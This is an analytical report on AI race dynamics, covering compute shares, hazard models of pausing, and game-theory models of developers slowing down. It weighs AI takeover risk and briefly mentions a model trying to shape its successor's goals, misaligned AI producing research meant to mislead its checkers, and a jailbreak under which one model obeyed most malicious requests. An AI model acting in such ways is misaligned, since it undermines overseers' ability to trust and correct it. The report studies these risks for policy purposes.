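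These shares are estimates, partly because smuggling is hard to trace. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought China compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Companies can also control compute located in other countries. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two large Chinese companies, train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres.

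The compute figures suggest that China might need less than a year to catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at equal capability, the pace the leader could reach with 1.7% of its compute. China has about 14% as much compute as the United States, which under Gan's square-root rule should let Chinese developers work at about 37% of the American pace. The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so the Chinese lab would work at about 53% of the American lab's pace.

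The table shows what Gan's equations imply if the leader has a six-month raw lead and stops for good when it reaches the start of the takeoff period. The leader would otherwise have finished in month 18. The two middle rows interpolate between cases Gan reports, and the last column extends the equations to the end of the takeoff period.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Draws level | Completes the takeoff period |
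| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% (Gan's main example) | Month 12 | About month 48 |
| 37% (from national shares of compute) | About month 8 | About month 32 |
| 53% (from Parrack's comparison of labs) | About month 7 | About month 28 |
| 100% (a rival with equal compute that copies nothing) | Month 4.4 | About month 20 |

The first three followers slow down after catching up because they no longer have anyone to copy. In Gan's main example, this slowdown matters more than the catch-up, and the follower takes another 36 months to finish. If China's own research is stronger than that example assumes, a permanent American halt would delay the end of the takeoff period by 10 to 14 months rather than 30. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year to catch up could still be right if Chinese companies get much less research out of each chip, for example because they have less engineering experience or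 must use more of their chips to serve customers.

The last row is closer to the situation of one company among American rivals. The rival catches up in less time than the raw lead because it has more compute now than the leader had six months earlier. It then continues at full speed, so even a permanent stop by the leader delays the end of the takeoff period by less than two months. One company's restraint therefore achieves far less than a whole country's, even when the raw lead is the same.

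These results assume that the stop is permanent. A temporary pause delays the end of the takeoff period by less than the length of the pause. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it for research, so a leader that pauses for the first 12 months restarts with four times as much compute and finishes in about month 23 instead of month 18. If the leader paused for 36 months, the follower in the main example would overtake it for a time, but the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6.

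### What a follower's abstention achieves

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch's index has come from an American company. If Chinese companies had stopped during that time, each new capability would probably have first appeared no later than it did. But restraint by developers behind the frontier can reduce other dangers.

Restraint by open-weight developers can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Companies that run closed models can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban users. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months is therefore also an estimate of how long defenders have after the first closed model gains a given hacking ability before criminals can run a comparable model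 themselves. If open-weight developers held back their best models, software companies would have longer to find and fix the weaknesses that those models could exploit.

Arrival dates can be calculated the same way here, but the relevant leader is the best open-weight developer. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, although it was behind the American frontier. If Z.ai had withheld it, wide availability would have waited for the next comparable open-weight model. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so if that model is at least as capable, the delay would have been less than two months if only Z.ai had abstained.

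A follower that abstains also removes a source of misuse, which matters most if its safeguards are weak and no equally capable model is as easy to misuse. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic also says that only three of thirteen leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the 94% figure comes from a government test.

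The leader may also feel less pressure. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. This is plausible, though Anthropic has not measured the effect. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also say that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

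Finally, a leader's pause achieves more when a follower also holds back. In the opening example, the third developer's pause adds nothing by itself but adds three months once the other two have paused. A follower can help even by only slowing down. In Gan's main example, a follower that cuts its research speed by a quarter takes 13.5 months instead of 12 to catch up with a halted leader. The follower's own systems can also cause a catastrophe, and in the same example they account for 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk when both countries race.

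### Whether compute, staff and customers move to rivals

The analysis so far holds the other developers' resources fixed. If a company's resources pass to its rivals when it stops, the rivals may reach the capability earlier. In the opening example, the leader's exit delays the capability from month 18 to month 20. The second developer could cancel that delay by working 11% faster from the start, which would take about 23% more compute under Gan's square-root rule.

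Compute could move between developers quite easily, because they rent much of it. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies can lease chips to another developer, and several of them train models of their own. Whether they would do so depends on the form of the restriction. A developer that closes down releases all the chips it rents, while one that stops training but keeps serving customers still needs its chips. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause requires the latter, and bars companies from using customers' data or outside AI-generated data to prepare for later training.

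The evidence on staff comes mainly from Amodei (2026), who has an interest in the answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company can attract staff by being careful. But adopting a safety practice while building leading models is different from falling behind, and some researchers will want to work wherever the strongest models are. Many staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that they want the option of slowing the whole field, but is weaker evidence that they would stay with a company that slowed alone.

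Amodei says that customers sometimes reward responsible practices too, but that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but their appeal will fade once rivals offer better ones. That could happen quickly, since the leading American companies have sometimes changed places within months. Most of the lost customers would probably go to other American companies at first. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

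The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before. In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed laws that would also bind its rivals, so the rise may reflect hopes for those laws rather than approval of the delay. Still, it is a small sign that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company enough to outweigh the rest of the news.

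## What the extra time is worth

The most capable systems may arrive a year or more later if the leading country stops, but the delay is usually much shorter if only one company does. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the basic reason for wanting either delay, which is that developers need time to learn how to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it. AI systems may take over most of that research, because human alignment researchers are few and slow, but the amount of time those systems have will still matter. To estimate how much a delay of some months changes the risk, we need an account of how danger builds up and how quickly research reduces it. Here too, we assume that rivals carry on as before.

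### Danger and safety knowledge

Gan models a developer's progress through the takeoff period, from AI that automates software engineering (capability F = 0) to AI that outperforms top human experts (F = 1). At full speed, with half of compute going to capability research and 5% to safety, this takes 18 months. Research keeps getting faster, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

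The model has two sources of danger. A capable system can cause a catastrophe while it is in use, and this state hazard, h(F), builds up month by month. A developer also takes a risk when it trains a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. This step hazard, k(F), builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long the step takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that shrinks both. The total hazard per month is:

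λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

At the baseline rate, S grows by 0.086 a month. An extra year adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be, since e^(−1.03) is 0.36. Each extra eight months roughly halves the hazard.

Waiting also adds some risk, since existing systems stay in use. Suppose a leader with no rivals pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period, continues its usual safety research and gains no extra compute. The pause itself adds only about 0.018 to cumulative hazard because the systems are still fairly weak, and it reduces the cumulative hazard of the later climb from 1.39 to 0.49. The total is 0.51, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%.

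Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the learning rate that reproduces them. The project was judging the effect of regulation under which independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each American company was running, and the government would cap that risk. "For the sake of example", the project supposed that this would lower the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

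Besides providing extra time, such a cap would change companies' incentives. A company that caught its model trying to shape the next model's goals would have a strong reason to withdraw that model, and companies would have more reason to choose safer but costlier designs. If these effects account for part of the drop in risk, extra time alone reduces risk by less than the risk model implies. For instance, if a year's pause would lower the risk only from 75% to 60%, 64% of the hazard would remain instead of 36%.

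The 18 months and the follower's distance behind the leader are also the project's judgments. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb. Gan presents all of these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the actual risk.

### What the leader does with a year

In the two-country version, the follower starts six months behind and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The probability that one of the countries causes a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do.

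The 36% figure understates how much the leader gains from its year here, because the leader moves its capability compute into safety research, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 55%. In the model, half of baseline learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so the leader learns about 2.2 times as fast. After a year at that rate, 11% of the hazard remains. Some of the benefit is lost after the restart, when the leader has four times as much compute, so its capabilities grow faster and it has less time to learn as they do. The leader's own risk still falls from 75% to about 20%.

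The year achieves much less if the leader uses it only to serve customers:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk |
| --- | --- |
| Races, with 5% of compute on safety | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute serving customers | 71% |
| Races, with 25% of compute on safety | 57% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with capability compute moved to safety | 29% |

More safety research without any delay removes 23 percentage points of risk, while a year's delay without dedicated safety compute removes nine. Combining more safety research with a year's delay removes 51. The AI Futures Project proposes the customers-only pause as a stopgap. It would also like to require safety research during a pause, but regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

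The follower's pause reduces the risk by only two more percentage points in the first year. It mainly lets both countries wait longer, since a leader pausing alone for more than 12 months would let the follower overtake it. If both pause, the risk falls to 7% at 24 months, 2.3% at 36 and 1.5% at 48, so most of the benefit comes in the first two years.

### The second country to arrive

All of these figures assume first-arrival closure, in which the danger from both countries ends once the first one finishes. Under independent closure, the second country remains dangerous until it has finished too. The results are very different:

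| | First-arrival closure | Even chance of either | Independent closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 62% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | 61% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 43% | 79% |

Gan does not report a result for a shared 12-month pause under independent closure. Solving the model's equations for that case gives about 94%, and the same method reproduces the 79% that Gan reports for a 24-month pause. The middle column averages the other two, for readers who think the two assumptions are equally likely to be right.

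Independent closure raises the risk so much because the follower still has most of its capability growth ahead when the leader finishes. The follower has less safety knowledge than the leader had and advances more slowly through the most dangerous levels, so it keeps highly capable, poorly understood systems in use for longer. In the race, the follower's own risk is more than 90%.

Whether a partial restriction seems to remove much risk or hardly any depends largely on which of these assumptions is used. Under first-arrival closure, a year's restraint by the leader reduces risk by 51 percentage points, and a year's restraint by both countries reduces it by 53. Restricting one of the two countries therefore gives nearly the whole benefit, provided that country is the leader. Under independent closure, a year's restraint by the leader reduces risk by only five points, although it improves the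 leader's own safety as much as before. A year's pause by both countries does no better, because the follower is held back mainly by a lack of safety knowledge, which it gains slowly. Even so, the chance of survival rises from about 1% to about 6%, a large proportional improvement.

First-arrival closure requires the country that finishes first to have its own systems under control, and to be able and willing to stop its rival's program, or protect the world from it, before the rival's systems become very dangerous. A country with AI better than any human expert might manage this by persuasion, by force or by giving its rival safer technology. It might also hesitate, or find that its advantage in research does not give it control over its rival.

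Independent closure is extreme in the other direction. In its main version, the follower keeps learning from the leader's capability research but not from its safety research. Someone who rejects first-arrival closure therefore doesn't have to accept the 94%, because the leader's time could also make the follower safer if the follower learns from the leader's safety research.

### If safety research does not spread

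Gan tests this by changing what the follower knows about safety, while keeping independent closure:

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast as the leader at full speed | Follower learns as fast as the leader at full speed | Follower learns half as fast and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
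| Slows throughout, with 7.7% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

A pause without sharing safety knowledge lowers the risk from 99% to 94%, and so does sharing without a pause. If the leader does both, the risk falls to 47%. Sharing during a race helps little because there is relatively little safety knowledge to share and little time to use it. A pause produces plenty of knowledge, but unless the leader shares it, it protects only the leader's own systems. The follower can also get most of this benefit by doing more research of its own, as the middle column shows.

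As in Grace's model, a developer's safety work is worth much more if it carries over to its rival. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of work. A follower can read a paper that describes a better way to train or monitor a model, but it may decline to use the method if it takes extra compute or makes the model less useful. It may also be unable to copy the staff, habits and security that made the method work.

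The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of mandatory safety research. This would help other developers and discourage companies from doing capability research under the name of safety, since their competitors would benefit too. But a company might then avoid testing safety methods on its newest algorithms for fear of revealing them, which would make the published research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The project suggests starting with about 5% of compute, letting auditors approve exceptions, and raising the share to something like 25% once the arrangement is producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

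### Estimates for whole plans

Another way to value time is to ask informed people how much risk would remain under different plans. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five plans, each requiring less political will than the last. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team works with limited compute inside a largely unconcerned company. In Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

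The AI Futures Project later drew up a similar set of plans for *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that it published in July 2026. Greenblatt was one of its six authors. Another of them, Eli Lifland, estimated how long the takeoff period would last under each plan and how likely the world would be to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports the figures, which appear here as the risk that remains:

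| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | About 6 years | 28% |
| B: the US sabotages China's program and spends the longer lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: US regulation, export controls and similar measures | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% |
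| D: companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 75% |

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but was confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The two co-authors' figures for Plan A, 7% and 28%, are far apart, but their versions of the plan differ, and Greenblatt's allows about four more years.

These estimates are for whole plans, so they don't isolate the effect of time. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D but carries 15 points less risk. Most of that difference must come from the company taking safety more seriously, since one extra month could hardly reduce risk that much. Going from Plan C to Plan C+ adds about five months and lowers risk by five points.

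A rough conversion is still possible. From C+ to A in *AI 2040*, the takeoff period grows by about four and a half years and cumulative hazard falls from 0.80 to 0.33. If the decline were steady, each extra year would leave 82% of the hazard. Greenblatt's two figures imply that each of the ten years leaves about 74%. Both are much less optimistic about a year than Gan's model:

| Basis | Hazard left after each extra year | Years needed to lower a 75% risk to 5% |
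| --- | --- | --- |
| Gan's baseline learning rate | 36% | About 3 |
| Greenblatt's Plans E and A | 74% | About 11 |
| *AI 2040*'s Plans C+ and A, from Hamamoto | 82% | About 17 |

The rates are not strictly comparable. A long international plan carries its own risks, such as cheating or a collapse of the agreement, which make its later years look less valuable. The model's weakness is its assumption that every further year of research removes the same share of the hazard. If there were instead a 20% chance that no achievable amount of safety research would help, the 75% risk would never fall below 15%, however long everyone waited. Including such a chance would bring the model closer to the two authors' figures.

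The repeated 75% is also weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. It appears in Greenblatt's Plan E, in *AI 2040*'s Plan D and in the example that Gan adopted, and all three trace back to overlapping members or collaborators of one small group.

### A year or two, or many years

In September 2026, Amodei claimed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he wrote that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. He rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but wants to slow AI development enough to steer it. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years. He thinks nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even accounting for companies' plans to speed up the research with AI.

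In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies put no more than 15% of their compute into capability research from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover and would use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement.

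Part of this disagreement is only apparent. The AI Futures Project's own example of what the United States might achieve without China is a fall in risk from 75% to 40%. That is a great reduction, so Amodei's September claim is compatible with the project's figures, but almost nobody would call a 40% risk very small. The November essay goes further, although it does not say how long reaching a "very small" risk would take or whether China would have to join.

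The remaining risk depends on the initial risk and the rate at which research lowers it. At Gan's baseline rate, two extra years would reduce a 10% risk to about 1%, a 75% risk to 16% and a 99% risk to 44%, ignoring the small danger of waiting itself. Someone who puts the initial risk at 10% and accepts that rate can reasonably hope that two years will be enough, but someone who puts it at 75% or accepts the slower rates can't. Yudkowsky and Soares put the initial risk near 100% and expect research to be even slower, so they think decades are needed.

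No experiment has measured the rate at which extra time reduces risk. Researchers can count safety papers or test whether new models misbehave less often, but the risk comes from systems that don't yet exist. The AI Futures Project and Amodei both base their estimates on judgment about how research on present models will carry over to much stronger ones. Amodei's estimate also assumes that companies will use the time for alignment. In the model, a year spent serving customers reduces risk far less than a year of safety research.

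### A month now or a month later

In 2023 many people called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Amodei believes a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have done much with the time. The models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do some of these things, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them.

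The AI Futures Project prefers a later delay because it expects progress to be more dangerous then and AI systems to be better able to help. It objects to a fixed limit on research compute partly because most of the time such a limit gains comes at relatively low levels of capability.

Gan's model supports the first half of this argument. In it, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the monthly hazard averages about 15 times its earlier level. But those months are also the most dangerous time for a developer to wait. With ordinary safety research and no growth in compute, a one-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11, while a pause at the halfway point lowers it by only about 0.035. The later pause helps less because the knowledge gained reduces risk over less of the takeoff period, and because the systems in use during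 that month are much more dangerous.

A late month of extra time is worth more than an early one if safety research is at least about twice as productive by then. The model allows for such a change, but its main version keeps productivity constant, so it leaves out the project's most important reason for waiting. Doubling productivity seems fairly easy if AI systems can do the work of many alignment researchers, but it is harder if the systems are misaligned, because people would then have to check research that might be intended to mislead them. A late slowdown can also backfire if a rival is racing, by letting the rival catch up when both have highly capable systems.

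Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns developers against waiting until their models are nearly dangerous before slowing down, because slowing down may work less well than expected. Thieves could also steal an almost dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before its developer decided to stop. A company that slows down now shows that it is serious, while a promise to slow down later is hard to believe and may leave countries too little time to reach an agreement.

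The AI Futures Project lists several reasons to begin early. Governments that plan to wait may change their minds before the planned date, or may not agree that AI has automated software engineering until it has passed more dangerous milestones. Early restrictions would also set a precedent and give officials some practice. Members of the project agree that the United States should slow down aggressively once AI automates software engineering, but disagree about whether it should already be doing so, partly because their median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

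Saving the delay for the right moment also requires a good forecast of how long the takeoff period will last. Gan cites forecasts from the project's own model in which the median length is 9 to 18 months, but the slowest 10% of outcomes take at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. When the takeoff period in Gan's model is 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best time to begin a pause moves from the first day to about month 15, and a pause of about 12 months leaves a global risk of 49% instead of 29%.

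## How rivals react when one developer slows

The estimates so far assume that rivals carry on as before. But when one developer slows down, its rivals' incentives change. They have less reason to fear losing the race, but a better chance of winning it if they hurry. Several researchers have used game theory to study which effect is stronger. Their results depend on assumed payoffs, and none of the models below uses data on how AI companies have responded to a competitor's pause.

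### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work still builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

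The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses:

s = μ / (en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Adding teams makes everyone less careful because lowering precautions leaves a team worse off only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more competitors.

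Suppose that enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that the range of capability is twice the advantage a team can gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. This is because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that has no need to cut corners.

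In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the best team's precautions equal Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

The effect on risk also depends on which team drops out. If the second-best of five teams drops out, the leader's advantage grows and the average risk falls from 67% to about 38%. If the leader drops out, it stays at 67%, because the new leader has on average the same lead over the next team as the old leader had. A follower that stopped alone caused no delay in the earlier comparison of arrival dates, but here its exit makes the leader safer, which supports Anthropic's claim that pressure from close rivals leads to fewer precautions. These results assume that every team learns of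 the exit before choosing its precautions, and that the first AI to arrive settles the outcome.

### Three companies and one prize

In Gan's model, three equally placed companies each decide what share of compute to put into capability research, while 5% always goes to safety, so they choose their speed rather than their precautions. Each goes through the takeoff period on its own compute, without copying the others. Survival has some value to a company in itself, and a survivor may also win a prize for commercial leadership. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

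When the three companies race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Under that rule, the share is 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%.

The difference has two causes. The first is competition for the prize. Each company gains by getting ahead of the others, but the three as a group gain nothing by all going faster, because one of them wins the prize at any speed. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A company that speeds up endangers all three but considers only the threat to its own value, which is a third of the total.

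Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset the companies' delay in receiving their payoffs. A company that counts only a third of the hazard requires three times that reduction, or 0.0075. The contest adds another 0.075, so a racing company will wait a month only if doing so lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

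| Forces at work | Capability research share | Takeoff period | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Either force alone would produce a much slower race. The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, while removing it after the hazard externality eliminates only 39%, for an average of 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

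The 18 months is an input to the model. Gan sets how strongly the contest rewards a head start so that companies race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong that reward must be if companies behave this way, but it is not evidence that they do. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward strength reproduces the assumed race.

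The 69-month figure also reflects the model's assumption that companies earn nothing from customers before completion, and so lose little by waiting. The best common rule that delays completion by at most 12 months leaves a 47% risk.

### How far the rivals slow down

Gan then restrains one company and lets the other two choose their best response. The table shows the results, along with the risk if the rivals had stayed at 50%, calculated from Gan's other figures.

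| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if rivals did not respond | Risk with their response | Risk if the same limit bound all three | Share of the common limit's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Limiting one company in three removes a little less than a third of the risk that the same limit would remove if it applied to all three. Most of that reduction comes from the limited company's own systems being safer. The rivals' response removes only about four more percentage points, even when the limited company almost stops. Under Gan's square-root rule, cutting research from 50% to 35% of compute slows the rivals very little, so they finish in about month 20 instead of month 18.

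The direction of the response is less certain than the table suggests. When one company falls far behind, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to nearly a half. Being slightly faster then shifts the odds more, which encourages racing. Each rival also has more to lose from a catastrophe, which encourages caution. Gan assumes the prize is worth three times what a surviving company has whether or not it wins. At exactly that value, the two effects cancel if the restraint is slight, and caution prevails if it is large. With a smaller prize, the rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

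A voluntary agreement at the common rule's speed would not last in this model. Each company would give up a month for a 0.0025 reduction in hazard, but it wants a reduction of 0.083 in return for a month, so it would do better by breaking the agreement.

Companies also react to progress in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across Gan's cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. So a careful company that shares its safety discoveries with rivals still makes them safer, but by less than if they didn't speed up in response.

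Publishing capability discoveries has the opposite effect on the race. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the systems of all three. Both forces would disappear, and companies would choose the same speed as under the common rule, even without one. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late, leave out private research and help foreign rivals, so this is a limiting case. It also requires every company to publish, because a single company that published while the others kept their findings secret would mainly help them catch up.

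Risk rises with the number of racing companies, as it does in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Two companies would take 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four or five would take under 15 months and run an 81% risk. These figures assume the same total hazard at any shared speed, regardless of the number of companies, so the increase comes entirely from stronger incentives to hurry.

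*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a single developer could promise to keep its monthly hazard below about 1% and reach each capability level no more than 12 months late. By the end of the takeoff period, the developer must have cut the hazard of its strongest system to about a fifty-seventh of what it would be without safety research. With all compute devoted to safety, that takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. The promise is therefore possible if safety research is productive enough.

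This model does not include rivals' reactions. It represents rivals only through the 12-month limit, which is based on the estimate that China would need a year to catch up if the United States halted. An American company with a lead of one or two months over its domestic competitors would have only 19 or 20 months in total. Spending 17 of them entirely on safety would leave almost no time to build the system. A country might be able to keep such a promise without losing its lead, but one company probably could not.

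### A dilemma or a coordination problem

People who say that restraint is futile often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game with the structure of Grace's arms race, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write down payoffs of this kind for two countries and then revise them:

| Payoffs to one country | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
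| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Revised payoffs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The revised payoffs lower the value of a mutual race because haste raises the risk of an AI takeover, nuclear war and other disasters. They also lower the value of racing alone because a small lead may not bring dominance, especially if the rival can steal the leading model or sabotage its data centre. A country still does better by racing if its rival races, but if its rival holds back, racing and holding back are worth the same to it. Only the ranking of the payoffs affects these choices, so if racing alone were worth slightly less, each country would want to do whatever the other did, as in Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom.

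Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, and so cause the race it fears. They add that a country that holds back makes racing less likely and can still use diplomacy or deterrence. As evidence that no full race had begun by mid-2025, they pointed to low government investment, researchers moving freely between countries and many openly released models. This evidence is mainly about governments, and companies may already have been competing much harder.

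Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, derive the conditions for restraint from a model of two companies. Each company's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which the company can change at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold, but the hazard of a disaster grows with that company's distance above it. Each unit of a company's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

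In one equilibrium, both companies always race. In another, called pacing, the follower runs at full speed while the leader waits for it. If the leader is already above the safety threshold, it may race a little further before stopping until the threshold rises to its level or the follower catches up. At the threshold, the leader advances only as fast as the threshold rises. Once the companies are level, they move forward together at that speed. The leader gives up its advantage, but its rival then also has reason to stay safe.

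Which equilibrium is possible depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold:

| Effective hazard | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| Low: below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Middle: between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| High: above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

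Both companies prefer to race if the hazard is below a lower limit, which is the extra profit growth they get when both race rather than both pace. The upper limit is what one company gains by racing when its rival's speed is fixed. If the hazard is above that, a leader would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, restraint benefits a company only if its rival slows down in response. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the two companies start level, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each per unit of its current profits, and racing together is worth 0.345. But a leader slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down gets 0.340 by waiting for the rival to catch up and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races, although both companies would be better off pacing.

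Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher, or companies are more patient. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Funding more safety research therefore does not by itself end a race that each company expects the other to continue.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the frontier, so a follower that stays behind adds no danger, and a leader that waits removes all the danger of further progress until someone overtakes it. In Gan's model, each company is a separate source of danger, and the risk stays at 57% when one of three nearly stops. If a second uncontrolled system just behind the frontier could also cause a catastrophe, Fudenberg and Koh's model overstates how much danger a waiting leader removes. In their model, a follower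 also has an unusual reason not to hold back, because a slower follower would take longer to catch up and so make the leader less willing to wait.

### What rivals can see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis by assuming a fixed lag before a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous. Each company develops slowly until it sees that the other has raced, then races permanently. A company that breaks the arrangement can therefore race unseen for the whole lag and keep the lead it has built.

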